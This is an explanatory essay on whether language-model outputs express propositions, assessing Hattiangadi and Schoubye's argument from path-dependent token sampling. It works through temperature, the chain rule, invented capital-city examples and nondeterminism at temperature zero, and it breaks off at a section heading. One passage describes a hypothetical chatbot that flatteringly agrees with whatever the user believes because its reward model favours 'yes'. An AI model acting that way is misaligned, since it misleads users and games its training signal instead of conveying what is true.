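# Path-dependence in language models and whether their outputs express propositions

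## How a language model produces a sentence, and what a proposition is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers are fluent and often correct, and most people who use them assume that their sentences mean what they would mean in a newspaper. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue instead that these sentences express no propositions, and so say nothing true or false. One of their reasons is that a model produces text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the pieces before it and usually on chance as well. Judging that reason requires knowing roughly how the model works and what philosophers mean by a proposition.

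### From prompt to sentence

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed set of tokens, called its vocabulary. Common English words are usually single tokens, while words in other languages are split more often. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, show the German word *Trägheit* ("inertia") split into three tokens. Many developers build the vocabulary with a method called byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. Token boundaries therefore depend on frequency rather than meaning, and many tokens mean nothing by themselves.

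Given a text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then samples a token, which means picking one at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds "all" to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of "the" is now 0.77 instead of 0.33. The program repeats these steps until it picks a special token that marks the end.

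Engineers call this autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general, for a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ, as Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, sets it out for philosophers:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

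The vertical bar means "given". Every factor after the first has earlier tokens to the right of the bar. Path-dependence means only that the tokens already in place constrain the choice of the next one. The basic procedure has no step for replacing an earlier token with a better one.

Question answering works the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is in the text, it gives "Darwin" a high probability. Jurafsky and Martin explain that answers are likely continuations of questions because the training text contained so many questions followed by answers.

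How much chance enters depends on a setting called temperature. The network's raw output is a score for each token, its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With uᵢ for the score of token i and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by a small T stretches the gaps between the scores before the exponential magnifies them, and dividing by a large T shrinks them. Take a user who asks for the capital of Spain, and pretend that only three tokens can open the answer: "Madrid" with a score of 2, "The" with 1 and "It" with 0. The probabilities, after rounding, are these.

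| First token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| The | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| It | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Temperature changes the size of the top token's lead but not the ranking. "Madrid" is about 7.4 times as likely as "The" at the lowest of these temperatures and only about 1.6 times as likely at the highest. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. The formula is undefined at exactly zero, so by convention a program at that setting skips the random draw and takes the most likely token. This is called greedy decoding. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, the same model given the same preceding text will then always produce the same string.

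Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, so developers seldom want it. Sampling at T = 1 occasionally derails a sentence, because the vocabulary contains many odd tokens that are each very improbable but together likely enough that one is sometimes chosen. Developers have therefore tended to use a temperature in between, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite 0.7 or 0.8 as the best setting.

*The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows how temperature affects real output. It compares one model's answers to a request for an unconventional cat name, made three times at each of three temperatures. At 0.2, the answers were all variants of "Sir Whiskerflame". At 1.4, they were "SpaghettiOs", "Zorblax" and "Sir Whiskerclaw of the Moonlit Mews". The answers varied less for a question with a settled answer, the origin of the Japanese name Kannon. The model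 gave the same basic derivation at every temperature, from Sanskrit through Chinese, and varied only the arrangement and detail. These few hand-picked outputs illustrate the effect of the setting but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

Users cannot always set the temperature. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user sends. The model's tokens may still depend on chance.

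In the Spanish example, the three openings might lead to "Madrid is the capital of Spain", "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and "It is Madrid". The first draw then determines only the wording. But suppose the first draw yields "The" and the text continues to "The capital of Spain is". The next draw could produce "Madrid" or, with some small probability, "Barcelona", so it determines whether the answer is right. The sampling rule is the same in both cases, and much of the dispute is about what, if anything, follows from that.

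The scores come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in a very large body of text and adjust its numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. They then train it on example answers to instructions, on judgments by people or other models about which of two responses is better, and on problems whose answers a program can check.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that, because a model was trained to predict tokens, that is all it does. This conclusion overlooks the later training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system can do. They also note that the most advanced models now produce intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The model generates this reasoning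 through the same loop, and the reasoning becomes part of the text on which the answer's tokens depend.

### Propositions and what people do with them

Anna wants to tell a colleague when a meeting starts. She can say "The meeting starts at three", "The meeting begins at three" or "Three o'clock is when the meeting starts". All three sentences tell him the same thing, and they are all true if the meeting starts at three and all false if it starts at four. The proposition is what they have in common. Sentences in different languages can also express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss".

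Philosophers want propositions to be what is true or false in the first place, what people believe and doubt, and what sentences mean. David Lewis suspected that the notion was "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on propositions quotes him and then stipulates that they are the sharable objects of attitudes such as belief, and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. Because propositions are sharable, Anna can believe the same proposition her colleague doubts.

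Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a more exact model, in which a proposition is a set of possible worlds and a possible world is a complete way things might have been. Anna's proposition is then the set of all worlds in which the meeting starts at three. They add that their argument doesn't depend on this choice, though how finely to distinguish propositions matters when deciding whether two answers say the same thing.

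The same words can also express two propositions. In an example of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, a speaker named Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She may mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. If the object in the window is a cricket bat, the sentence is false on the first reading and true on the second. What a sentence expresses on a particular occasion is its sentence content. The conventions of English narrow the content of Sita's sentence to a couple of candidates, and something about the occasion has to determine which one she expresses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it is the speaker's intention, which their opponents dispute.

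Speaker meaning is what a person intends to convey by producing a sentence. It often goes beyond the sentence's content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives an example from the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Someone asks where John spends the summer, and another person replies, "Somewhere in Canada". The content of the reply is that John spends the summer somewhere in Canada. The person replying also conveys that they don't know where in Canada, since a cooperative speaker who knew would have been more specific. The intention to convey a certain content to an audience is called a communicative intention.

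What a sentence means can also conflict with what the speaker has in mind. A man giving directions says "The station is on the left" when he means the right. His sentence still means that the station is on the left, so it is false. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, rely on the general point that even people, who do have communicative intentions, can produce language that departs from what they had in mind.

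A person asserts a proposition by putting it forward as true. The logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of an utterance from its force, and a conditional shows why. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" with their usual content, but does not claim that it is raining and may not know whether it is. Charles Sanders Peirce made the same separation by noting that one can affirm, deny or doubt the same proposition, ask whether it holds, or command someone to make it true.

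Belief is the attitude of taking something to be the case. It need not involve conscious thought. Most adults believe at every moment that they have heads, though they rarely think about it. People can also believe something without asserting it. The encyclopedia's entry on belief gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. A liar, by contrast, asserts something without believing it. J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, treated an insincere assertion as an abuse of the act, but one in which the speaker has still asserted something. Philosophers disagree about what belief consists in. Some hold that it requires an internal representation with the right content, and others that it is a matter of how someone is disposed to act and react.

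### Three claims about one output

In Stone and Stojnić's example, a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain, and the output is "Madrid is the capital of Spain". One claim about this output is that it has content, meaning that the sentence expresses the proposition that Madrid is the capital of Spain, which is true. A second claim is that the model asserts that proposition, and a third is that the model believes it.

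The human cases show that content, assertion and belief don't always occur together. The words inside the "if" clause have content that nobody asserts, the liar asserts without believing, and the Muscovite believes without asserting. People also accept some of these claims about chatbots and not others. Stone and Stojnić defend the claim that a chatbot's words have content, and say that this requires no mind, intention or rational agency in the machine. They set aside whether Claude itself means anything. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a much stronger claim. They start from the everyday observation that the chatbot answered the question, and argue that nothing can answer a question without the beliefs and intentions that make answering a coherent act.

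A language model produces text one token at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones and usually on chance. This raises three separate questions: whether the process shows that the text has no content, that the model asserts nothing, or that it believes nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the text has content. If they are right, it is also doubtful that the model asserts anything, because it is hard to see how it could assert something with a sentence that expresses nothing. But the model might still have beliefs, since many philosophers credit animals with beliefs even though animals produce no sentences.

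## The argument from path-dependence, premise by premise

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if their producer has certain intentions and beliefs. They then argue that language models have no intentions or beliefs of the right kind, so their outputs mean nothing. Path-dependence is one of several considerations they offer for the claim that models lack these attitudes, and they don't use it to argue that meaning requires them. They wrote the paper for Cappelen and Sterken's *Communicating with AI* (2026), a collection of philosophical essays from Oxford University Press. Herman Cappelen, one of the editors, is among the opponents they answer.

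Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that chatbots are useful. If an ant crawling in the sand left a trail shaped like the words "A bat is stuck in the window", a passer-by would read it as a sentence while knowing that the ant had said nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people read chatbot output the same way. A reader in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote the text, gives it what they call an "ersatz" meaning, and often learns something true as a result.

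### Intentions, explicit and implicit

The argument that meaning requires intentions starts with ambiguous sentences, such as Sita's about the bat. It then extends to marks and sounds in general, which have meaning only by convention, and conventions differ from place to place. In Canada "boot" means footwear, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that if Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention is needed to determine which variety of English she is speaking. But what she can intend is limited. Among Canadians in Toronto, she can't use the sentence to talk about a car, because she has no reason to think anyone would understand her. They conclude that expressing a proposition takes a belief about what the sentence means, a desire or intention to express that proposition, and a belief about how others are likely to interpret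 it.

This requirement seems too demanding, since children talk without having the concept of a convention, and few adults could state the conventions for the words they use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the attitudes can be implicit. An explicit attitude is a thought made of concepts, which its owner can put into words. An implicit attitude is information encoded in how a system works, which shows in the system's behaviour though the system may be unable to state it.

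On this account, Sita's implicit beliefs about English consist in a correspondence between her concepts and the words she understands. An implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. Her intention to assert a proposition p is "encoded in the fact that her thought that p explains her linguistic ...". If a thought about a flying mammal leads her to say "bat", she intends the mammal, even if she never resolved to.

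This definition determines what would count as evidence against them. It requires the speaker to have an internal state that has the right content and explains the words, but the speaker doesn't have to be able to report the intention. A fluent answer doesn't show that these conditions are met. Decoding information about p from a network's internal activity isn't enough either because, as Millière and Buckner point out, the network may not rely on that information. The researcher has to alter the state and see whether the output changes to match.

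Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains the logic of such a test with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks in Paris and Berlin. In one version, a single internal component handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower. In another, the network has memorised each sentence separately. The two versions can give identical answers, but altering the shared component changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while altering one memorised sentence changes only one. Budding credits only the version with the shared component with "tacit knowledge" of where the tower is. The term comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, whose work Hattiangadi and Schoubye also cite in explaining implicit beliefs.

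Davies himself thought that neural networks could not have tacit knowledge, because the same word produces somewhat different patterns of activity in different contexts. Budding answers that similar patterns are enough if the network processes them in the same way. She cites experiments by Meng and colleagues as preliminary evidence that some real models do this. When the researchers edited one stored fact, the model's answers to related prompts also changed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this result and still object, because they hold that a network's vectors, the lists of numbers it computes with, can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. An opponent of the argument therefore has to show both that a state explains the model's words and that it has the content in question.

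Jacob Andreas proposed something close to an implicit intention three years before Hattiangadi and Schoubye's paper. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that a model can infer properties of an agent likely to have written the text so far. These representations can then influence what the model generates next, as a person's communicative intentions influence what the person says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition calls for this kind of connection. However, the intentions the model represents would be those of a likely author, which leaves open whether any of them is the model's own.

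### Sita's directions and the model's

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack implicit attitudes, including that tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units and that the token "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. But the vector is the same only at the network's input. Millière and Buckner describe how each layer then revises a token's vector using the surrounding tokens, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the model can link "it" to "the class".

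They also observe that engineers train the same type of network on images, brain scans and protein structures. From this they infer that nothing in its vectors encodes that the data are language. They argue further that, since developers train a language model from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs it has are about statistical correlations between tokens, and any implicit intention is to predict the next one. This last argument is open to Millière and Buckner's objection that a training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does.

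Hattiangadi and Schoubye introduce path-dependence with a comparison. Someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, a neighbourhood in Queens, to New York University. She tells them to take the F train from Roosevelt Avenue and get off at West 4th Street. On their account, she first connects the two names with her concepts of the two places, and so understands the question. This gives her a representation of the possible answers, which are the possible ways of making the trip. She then searches her memory and recovers the beliefs that the F train goes from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street and that West 4th Street is near the university. These beliefs and her desire to answer sincerely lead her to speak, and the fact that they lead her to speak constitutes her implicit intention.

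She can still choose her words. She could say "Get the F at Roosevelt Avenue and ride it to West 4th Street", or put the destination first. Hattiangadi and Schoubye stress that she chooses freely, but among wordings that can all express the same propositions.

They describe the model quite differently, as converting the question into vectors and building an answer token by token, starting perhaps with only the letter "Y". They say the model has stored how likely tokens such as "Ja", "ck" and "son" are to occur with others, not memories of Jackson Heights or of the way to the university. The candidate tokens at each step have no proposition in common, and because each selection constrains the later ones, sampling a different token early on can lead to a different answer. One run might recommend the F train and another a train that doesn't go there. They argue that at any temperature above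 zero, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question in a way that sensitivity to context could not explain. As evidence they cite hallucinations, the false statements that models produce alongside true ones.

Much of this contrast comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye's choice of words. They describe Sita in terms of concepts and beliefs, and the model in terms of tokens and vectors. A description of Sita that mentioned only neurons would also leave out her beliefs, but it wouldn't follow that she had none. They also still need to show that the model has no memory of the route. The conflicting answers are better evidence, because anyone can observe them without first deciding how to describe the inside of the model.

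### The premises

Hattiangadi and Schoubye develop the comparison over several paragraphs and don't number its steps. It can be set out as follows.

1. A human speaker's candidate wordings share a proposition, because an attitude she already has selects them.
2. A model's candidates share no proposition, and the same question can get conflicting answers with no difference in context.
3. Words express a proposition, or are an assertion of it, or voice a belief in it, only if a state with that content explains their production.
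4. Given premise 2, no such state lies behind a model's words.

From premises 3 and 4 it follows that a model's words express no proposition, assert nothing and voice no belief.

Premise 1 is nearly explicit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye state that Sita's wordings can all express the same propositions, and they describe her beliefs as leading her to speak. The reconstruction adds only the word "because", which the example suggests. The premise covers only the choice of wording. If Sita also knows a bus route, she may recommend the train one day and the bus the next, and those answers express different propositions. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, she chooses between the routes before she chooses her words, when she recalls what she knows.

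Both halves of premise 2 are explicit, but the first is about tokens and the second is about whole responses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the tokens available at one step have nothing in common, and that whole responses from different runs can be inconsistent. Only the whole responses can fairly be compared with Sita's wordings, which are whole sentences. If she had to choose between opening with "You" and opening with "Get", those words would share no proposition either. So "candidates" in premise 2 should mean complete answers. On that reading, the first half is too strong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that conflicting answers are possible, which means only that nothing guarantees a shared proposition. A model might still give the same answer in different words on nearly every run.

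Premise 3 is added here as a general principle. Where it concerns content, it combines Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claims that a speaker needs an intention to express a proposition and that such an intention consists in a thought's explaining her words. Extending it to assertion and belief goes beyond their text. They state outright that models lack the attitudes in premise 4, but they leave the reader to infer this from premise 2, and the words "given premise 2" make that inference explicit. The argument depends mainly on that inference, and their wording allows two readings of it.

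### Proof or evidence

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their discussion of models by stating that models "cannot have implicit attitudes of a suitable kind", but they introduce the comparison with Sita more cautiously, as "suggesting" that models lack semantic beliefs and communicative intentions. Path-dependence therefore either rules out the kind of state premise 3 requires, on the strong reading, or is only evidence against it, on the weaker one.

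The strong reading needs a principle that premise 1 doesn't provide, namely that whenever a state with a certain content explains an answer, every answer the speaker might have given has that content too. A prank shows that this principle is false. Suppose Sita tosses a coin to decide whether to help the stranger. If it lands heads, she will say that the F train stops at West 4th Street, and if it lands tails, she will say that it doesn't. Her possible answers contradict each other, and the context is the same for both. Whichever she gives, an intention with the same content as her answer explains her words.

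A defender of the strong reading could reply that her candidates should be counted only after the coin has landed, when they all share a proposition. That seems right, but it changes the question about the model to whether some state fixes the content of an answer once a particular run is under way. Two runs that end in conflicting answers don't settle this, because each could have had its own such state. Premise 2 therefore can't establish premise 4 by itself.

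The weaker reading survives this example, since most people don't answer questions by tossing coins. How much support it gives premise 4 depends on how often conflicting answers would come from a producer with such a state, compared with a producer without one. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

odds of a state, given conflict = prior odds × P(conflict | state) / P(conflict | no state)

Suppose someone starts with even odds that a content-bearing state lies behind a model's answers, and expects conflicting answers from 80% of producers without such a state and 10% of producers with one (the numbers are invented). Seeing a conflict should lower their odds to 1 to 8, or a probability of about 11%. If they instead expect conflict from 40% of producers with such a state, the odds fall only to 1 to 2, or about 33%. So it matters how often people contradict themselves when asked the same question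 twice. Other evidence can raise the odds again, such as an experiment that finds and alters such a state. On the strong reading, P(conflict | state) is zero, so a single conflict lowers the probability of a state to zero and no later finding can raise it.

### Three versions of premise 3

Premise 3 covers three attributions, and each calls for a different kind of state.

| Version | What is attributed | State that must explain the words |
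|---|---|---|
| 3a | The sentence has content | An intention to express the proposition |
| 3b | The model asserts the proposition | An intention to put the proposition forward as true |
| 3c | The sentence voices a belief of the model's | A belief in the proposition |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye need 3a, the version that Stone and Stojnić reject. Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbot text is meaningful, it is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions, and chatbots have none. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the first claim, while Stone and Stojnić give up the second.

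Stone and Stojnić's reasons for doubting that chatbots have such intentions don't involve path-dependence. Developers train chatbots to score well with a reward model, a program that rates text by how well it would continue a conversation. Nothing guarantees that the reward model consistently gives higher scores to texts that convey one proposition. Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds, "I think it's P." A flattering chatbot outputs "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right, because the reward model scores the word "yes" highly whatever it is used to say. Premise 4 could therefore be true even if the argument from path-dependence failed, and a model's sentences could have content even if premise 4 were true.

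Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that models assert anything, and note that the models' outputs would then not count as testimony. But they derive this denial from the absence of content. Version 3b would support the same denial without 3a, since a sentence could have its ordinary content without anyone putting it forward as true. The state 3b requires can't be a belief, because a liar asserts something without believing it, so premise 3 uses the broader word "state".

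Version 3c is close to true by definition, since to voice a belief is to speak because of it. It implies only that if no belief explains a model's words, the words don't voice one. The model might still have beliefs that play no part in producing its words, as the silent Muscovite did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have beliefs about places and people, mainly because of how models encode text and how developers train them. To reach that conclusion from path-dependence, they would need to add that a system that gives conflicting answers to a question has no settled belief about it.

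## Path-dependence, randomness and context told apart

Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute a model's conflicting answers, the subject of premise 2, to path-dependence combined with a temperature above zero. A system can have either of these properties without the other. A text generator is path-dependent if the tokens it has already chosen affect the probabilities of later ones. It is random if the same input can lead to different outputs. It is sensitive to context if its output depends on the circumstances of the question, such as who is asking or what they said earlier.

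### Next-word probabilities for any speaker

The formula for the probability of a text, p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), is the chain rule of probability, a theorem that holds whatever produced the text. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves it for strings of any length. Let π(y) be the total probability of all strings that begin with y. After y, the next symbol is a with probability π(ya) / π(y), and the string stops with probability p(y) / π(y). Multiplying these fractions along a sentence leaves only the probability of the sentence. So any distribution over sentences, including a person's, can be described exactly by next-word probabilities.

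Suppose that when colleagues ask Anna about her meeting, she says "The meeting starts at three" 50% of the time, "The meeting begins at three" 30% of the time, and "Three o'clock is when the meeting starts" 20% of the time. Her first word is "The" with probability 0.8. After "The meeting", the probability of "starts" is 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. Every other word in "The meeting starts at three" is certain given the words before it, so the probability of the whole sentence is 0.8 × 0.625, or 0.5. A program that drew Anna's words one at a time from these probabilities would produce each of her three sentences as often as she does.

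By the definition above, Anna is path-dependent too. If she opens with "Three", her next word is "o'clock", and if she opens with "The", it is "meeting". Grammar alone ensures something like this for every speaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore need a claim about the process that produces the words. A language model computes a distribution and picks a token at every step, and presumably Anna doesn't. The probabilities alone don't reveal the process, since the chain rule works in any order. *Thinking into the Future* (2026), a paper on training models to look ahead, stresses that left to right is only one possible factorisation. We could also list the probabilities of Anna's last word, then of the word before it given the last, and so on, without implying that she produces her words in that order.

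The fractions also show that a model can choose one token at a time and still account for what could come later. The probability of opening with "The" is the total probability of every sentence that begins that way. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes language models as estimating totals of this kind. A model that scored only whole texts could write token by token if it added up the scores of all possible continuations at each step. There are too many continuations to add up, so an autoregressive network learns to estimate the result directly. It might do so with or without representing the content of any continuation.

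### Order, chance and context

Sequential choice and chance can occur in any combination.

| | Without chance | With chance |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | Greedy decoding | Sampling at a temperature above zero |
| Whole sentence at once | A recorded announcement | Drawing a sentence from a list |

Greedy decoding is path-dependent, since each token affects the next, but the same input always produces the same text. A program that picks finished sentences at random from a list is not path-dependent, but it will eventually contradict itself if the list contains both "The F train stops at West 4th Street" and "The F train doesn't stop at West 4th Street". A language model can also contradict itself without path-dependence. If a user demands a one-word answer and the model samples "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday, no earlier token of the answer influenced either choice.

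So the conflicts come from chance. Path-dependence carries the result of an early draw through the rest of the answer, which also keeps the answer coherent. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe what can go wrong when a model picks several tokens at once, so that none can depend on the others. If "she sells" and "they sell" are both possible, the model may produce "she sell".

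Engineers can also remove the randomness and keep the path-dependence. A computer usually gets its random draws from a formula that starts with a number called a seed, and the same seed yields the same draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets users set a seed for each request, so that a model gives the same output whenever the input and seed are the same, even above temperature zero. Fixing a seed seems very unlikely to give meaning to words that otherwise had none.

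Context is a separate source of variation. At two o'clock Anna says "The meeting starts in an hour", and at ten to three she says "The meeting starts in ten minutes". Her sentences express different propositions, and both are true. Likewise, a model might recommend the F train to one user and a bus to another who has said they hate the subway. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are discussing runs in which the context is the same, and they are right that sampling can produce conflicting answers in such runs.

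Engineers, however, use "context" for all the text the network has as input, including the answer so far. In this sense, two runs have different contexts once they have drawn different tokens. Path-dependence is a model's sensitivity to this kind of context. It explains how one draw can change everything after it, but it doesn't reconcile the conflicting answers, because the question and the user's situation are the same in both runs.

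### The capital of Australia

An invented example shows how much of the variation in a model's answers is in their content. A user asks for the capital of Australia. The model opens with "Canberra" (probability 0.50), "The capital is" (0.40) or "Sydney" (0.10), where "The capital is" counts as one token for simplicity. After "The capital is", it continues with "Canberra" (0.95) or "Sydney" (0.05). In reply to this question, "Canberra" alone expresses the same proposition as "The capital is Canberra".

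| Complete answer | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 |
| Sydney | 0.10 |
| The capital is Sydney | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The correct content has a probability of 0.50 + 0.38, or 0.88. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the openings have probabilities of about 0.595, 0.381 and 0.024, and "Canberra" follows "The capital is" with probability 0.997. The correct content then has a total probability of about 0.975. At T = 2 the total falls to about 0.74.

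If the user asks twice at T = 1, the chance of getting the same wording both times is 0.50² + 0.38² + 0.10² + 0.02², or about 0.40, so the two answers differ in wording about 60% of the time. The chance of getting the same content is 0.88² + 0.12², or about 0.79, so they differ in content only about 21% of the time. Counting different strings would therefore greatly overestimate how often this model contradicts itself.

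Now imagine a machine that first draws a content, Canberra with probability 0.88 or Sydney with probability 0.12, and then a wording. For Canberra, it picks the one-word answer with probability 0.50 / 0.88, or about 0.57. For Sydney, it does so with probability 0.10 / 0.12, or about 0.83. Otherwise it picks the full sentence. Multiplying the content and wording probabilities gives the same four probabilities as in the table. The two machines therefore make the same mistakes and contradict themselves equally often, and a user couldn't tell from any number of answers which machine had produced them. Variability alone can't show whether the content came first.

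Adjusting the temperature would not necessarily distinguish the second machine from the token-by-token model, because its builder could store matching probabilities for every setting. If the temperature instead acted on the draw between contents, Canberra would have a probability of about 0.982 at T = 0.5, compared with 0.975 for the token-by-token model, and a user could detect the difference with enough samples.

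People who know how the machines work can tell them apart. Once either has printed "The capital is", an onlooker should expect "Canberra" with probability 0.95. In the content-first machine, that number reflects only the onlooker's ignorance, because the machine has already drawn the city. In the token-by-token model, the draw is still to come, so nothing inside the network can have fully determined the city. The network can only favour one, perhaps so strongly that the draw hardly matters. Experiments on the internal states of real networks are needed to find out whether they do this before they produce the relevant words.

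Choosing the content at random first would not satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye either, because picking randomly between two city names is not thinking about Australia.

### Whole answers and single tokens

Comparing Sita's sentences with the model's whole answers instead of its tokens still leaves a mismatch. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider Sita's options after she has decided what to say, when only the wording is open, but they consider the model's options before anything has narrowed them down. Before Sita decides, her possible answers need not share a proposition either, since she may know of both a train and a bus. And the model's answers that name Canberra share a proposition, just as Sita's wordings do.

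The model's candidates differ from Sita's in degree when the two are compared at the same stage. The whole answers in the Australian example don't all express the same proposition, but neither do the answers of anyone who sometimes makes a mistake. Researchers can measure how often a real model's answers agree.

The order of events still differs. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita settles the proposition before the words. In 40% of its runs, the example model produces "The capital is" while the city is still open. But a model that reasons in writing before it answers can also reach Sita's position. If its reasoning ends with "so it's Canberra, not Sydney", those tokens make nearly every likely answer a wording of the same proposition. Here path-dependence produces the pattern that premise 1 describes in people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the reasoning is as meaningless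 as the answer, but they would need a reason other than disagreement among the final answers.

They also object that some tokens, such as the "ck" in "Jackson", mean nothing by themselves. But people also build meaningful sentences from meaningless parts. Sita might type her directions, pressing "J", then "a", then "c". No letter contributes a meaning to the sentence, and each one limits what she can sensibly press next. Syllables work the same way in speech, and nobody concludes that typed or spoken sentences say nothing.

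A defender could answer that Sita presses "J" because she has already chosen the word "Jackson", and that she chose the word because of what she wants to say. That is probably true, but the argument then depends on what explains her choices rather than on the size of the pieces. Engineers could in principle give the model a vocabulary of only complete sentences, so that every token had a standard meaning and every answer took one draw, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have no more reason than before to credit it with an intention.

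### A model at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model in theory gives only one answer to each input. If conflicting answers were the evidence that a model's words express no content, a user could remove that evidence by changing a setting. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye's points about training and the ambiguity of vectors would still apply, so they would presumably deny that text generated at temperature zero means anything.

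A single fixed answer also doesn't show which content the model assigns the most probability to. Suppose the openings in the example were instead "Sydney" (0.40), "Canberra" (0.35) and "The capital is" (0.25). Greedy decoding would give "Sydney" every time. At T = 1, the same model would name Canberra about 59% of the time, because the probability of that answer is split between two openings.

In practice, a model's outputs often vary even at temperature zero. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported an experiment in which a large open Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

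The cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depended on how many requests the server was handling together, which changes with the number of other users. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, so the model picks a different token. Because of path-dependence, that token can then change the rest of the text. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 texts were identical.

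This variation doesn't come from the sampler, and it isn't sensitivity to context in any sense that matters for meaning, since other users' requests have no bearing on where Feynman was born. The first split also shows that answers can differ in content without conflicting. "Queens" and "New York City" can both be true because Queens is part of New York City.

*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) estimates the size of this effect in commercial systems by finding the temperature at which a stable reference model would vary as much as each system does when set to zero. The estimates were 0.075 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are rough, since the two reference models gave 0.05 and 0.10 for GPT-4.1 nano, and newer models have since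 replaced the ones tested. Messina and Scotta also cut every answer off at 32 tokens, which would have hidden all the variation in the Feynman experiment.

At a temperature of 0.075, noise changes the content of an answer only where two contents are almost tied. The original Australian example would give the full sentence instead of the single word about once in 20 answers, but it would name Sydney less than once in a billion.

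### Models that do not write from left to right

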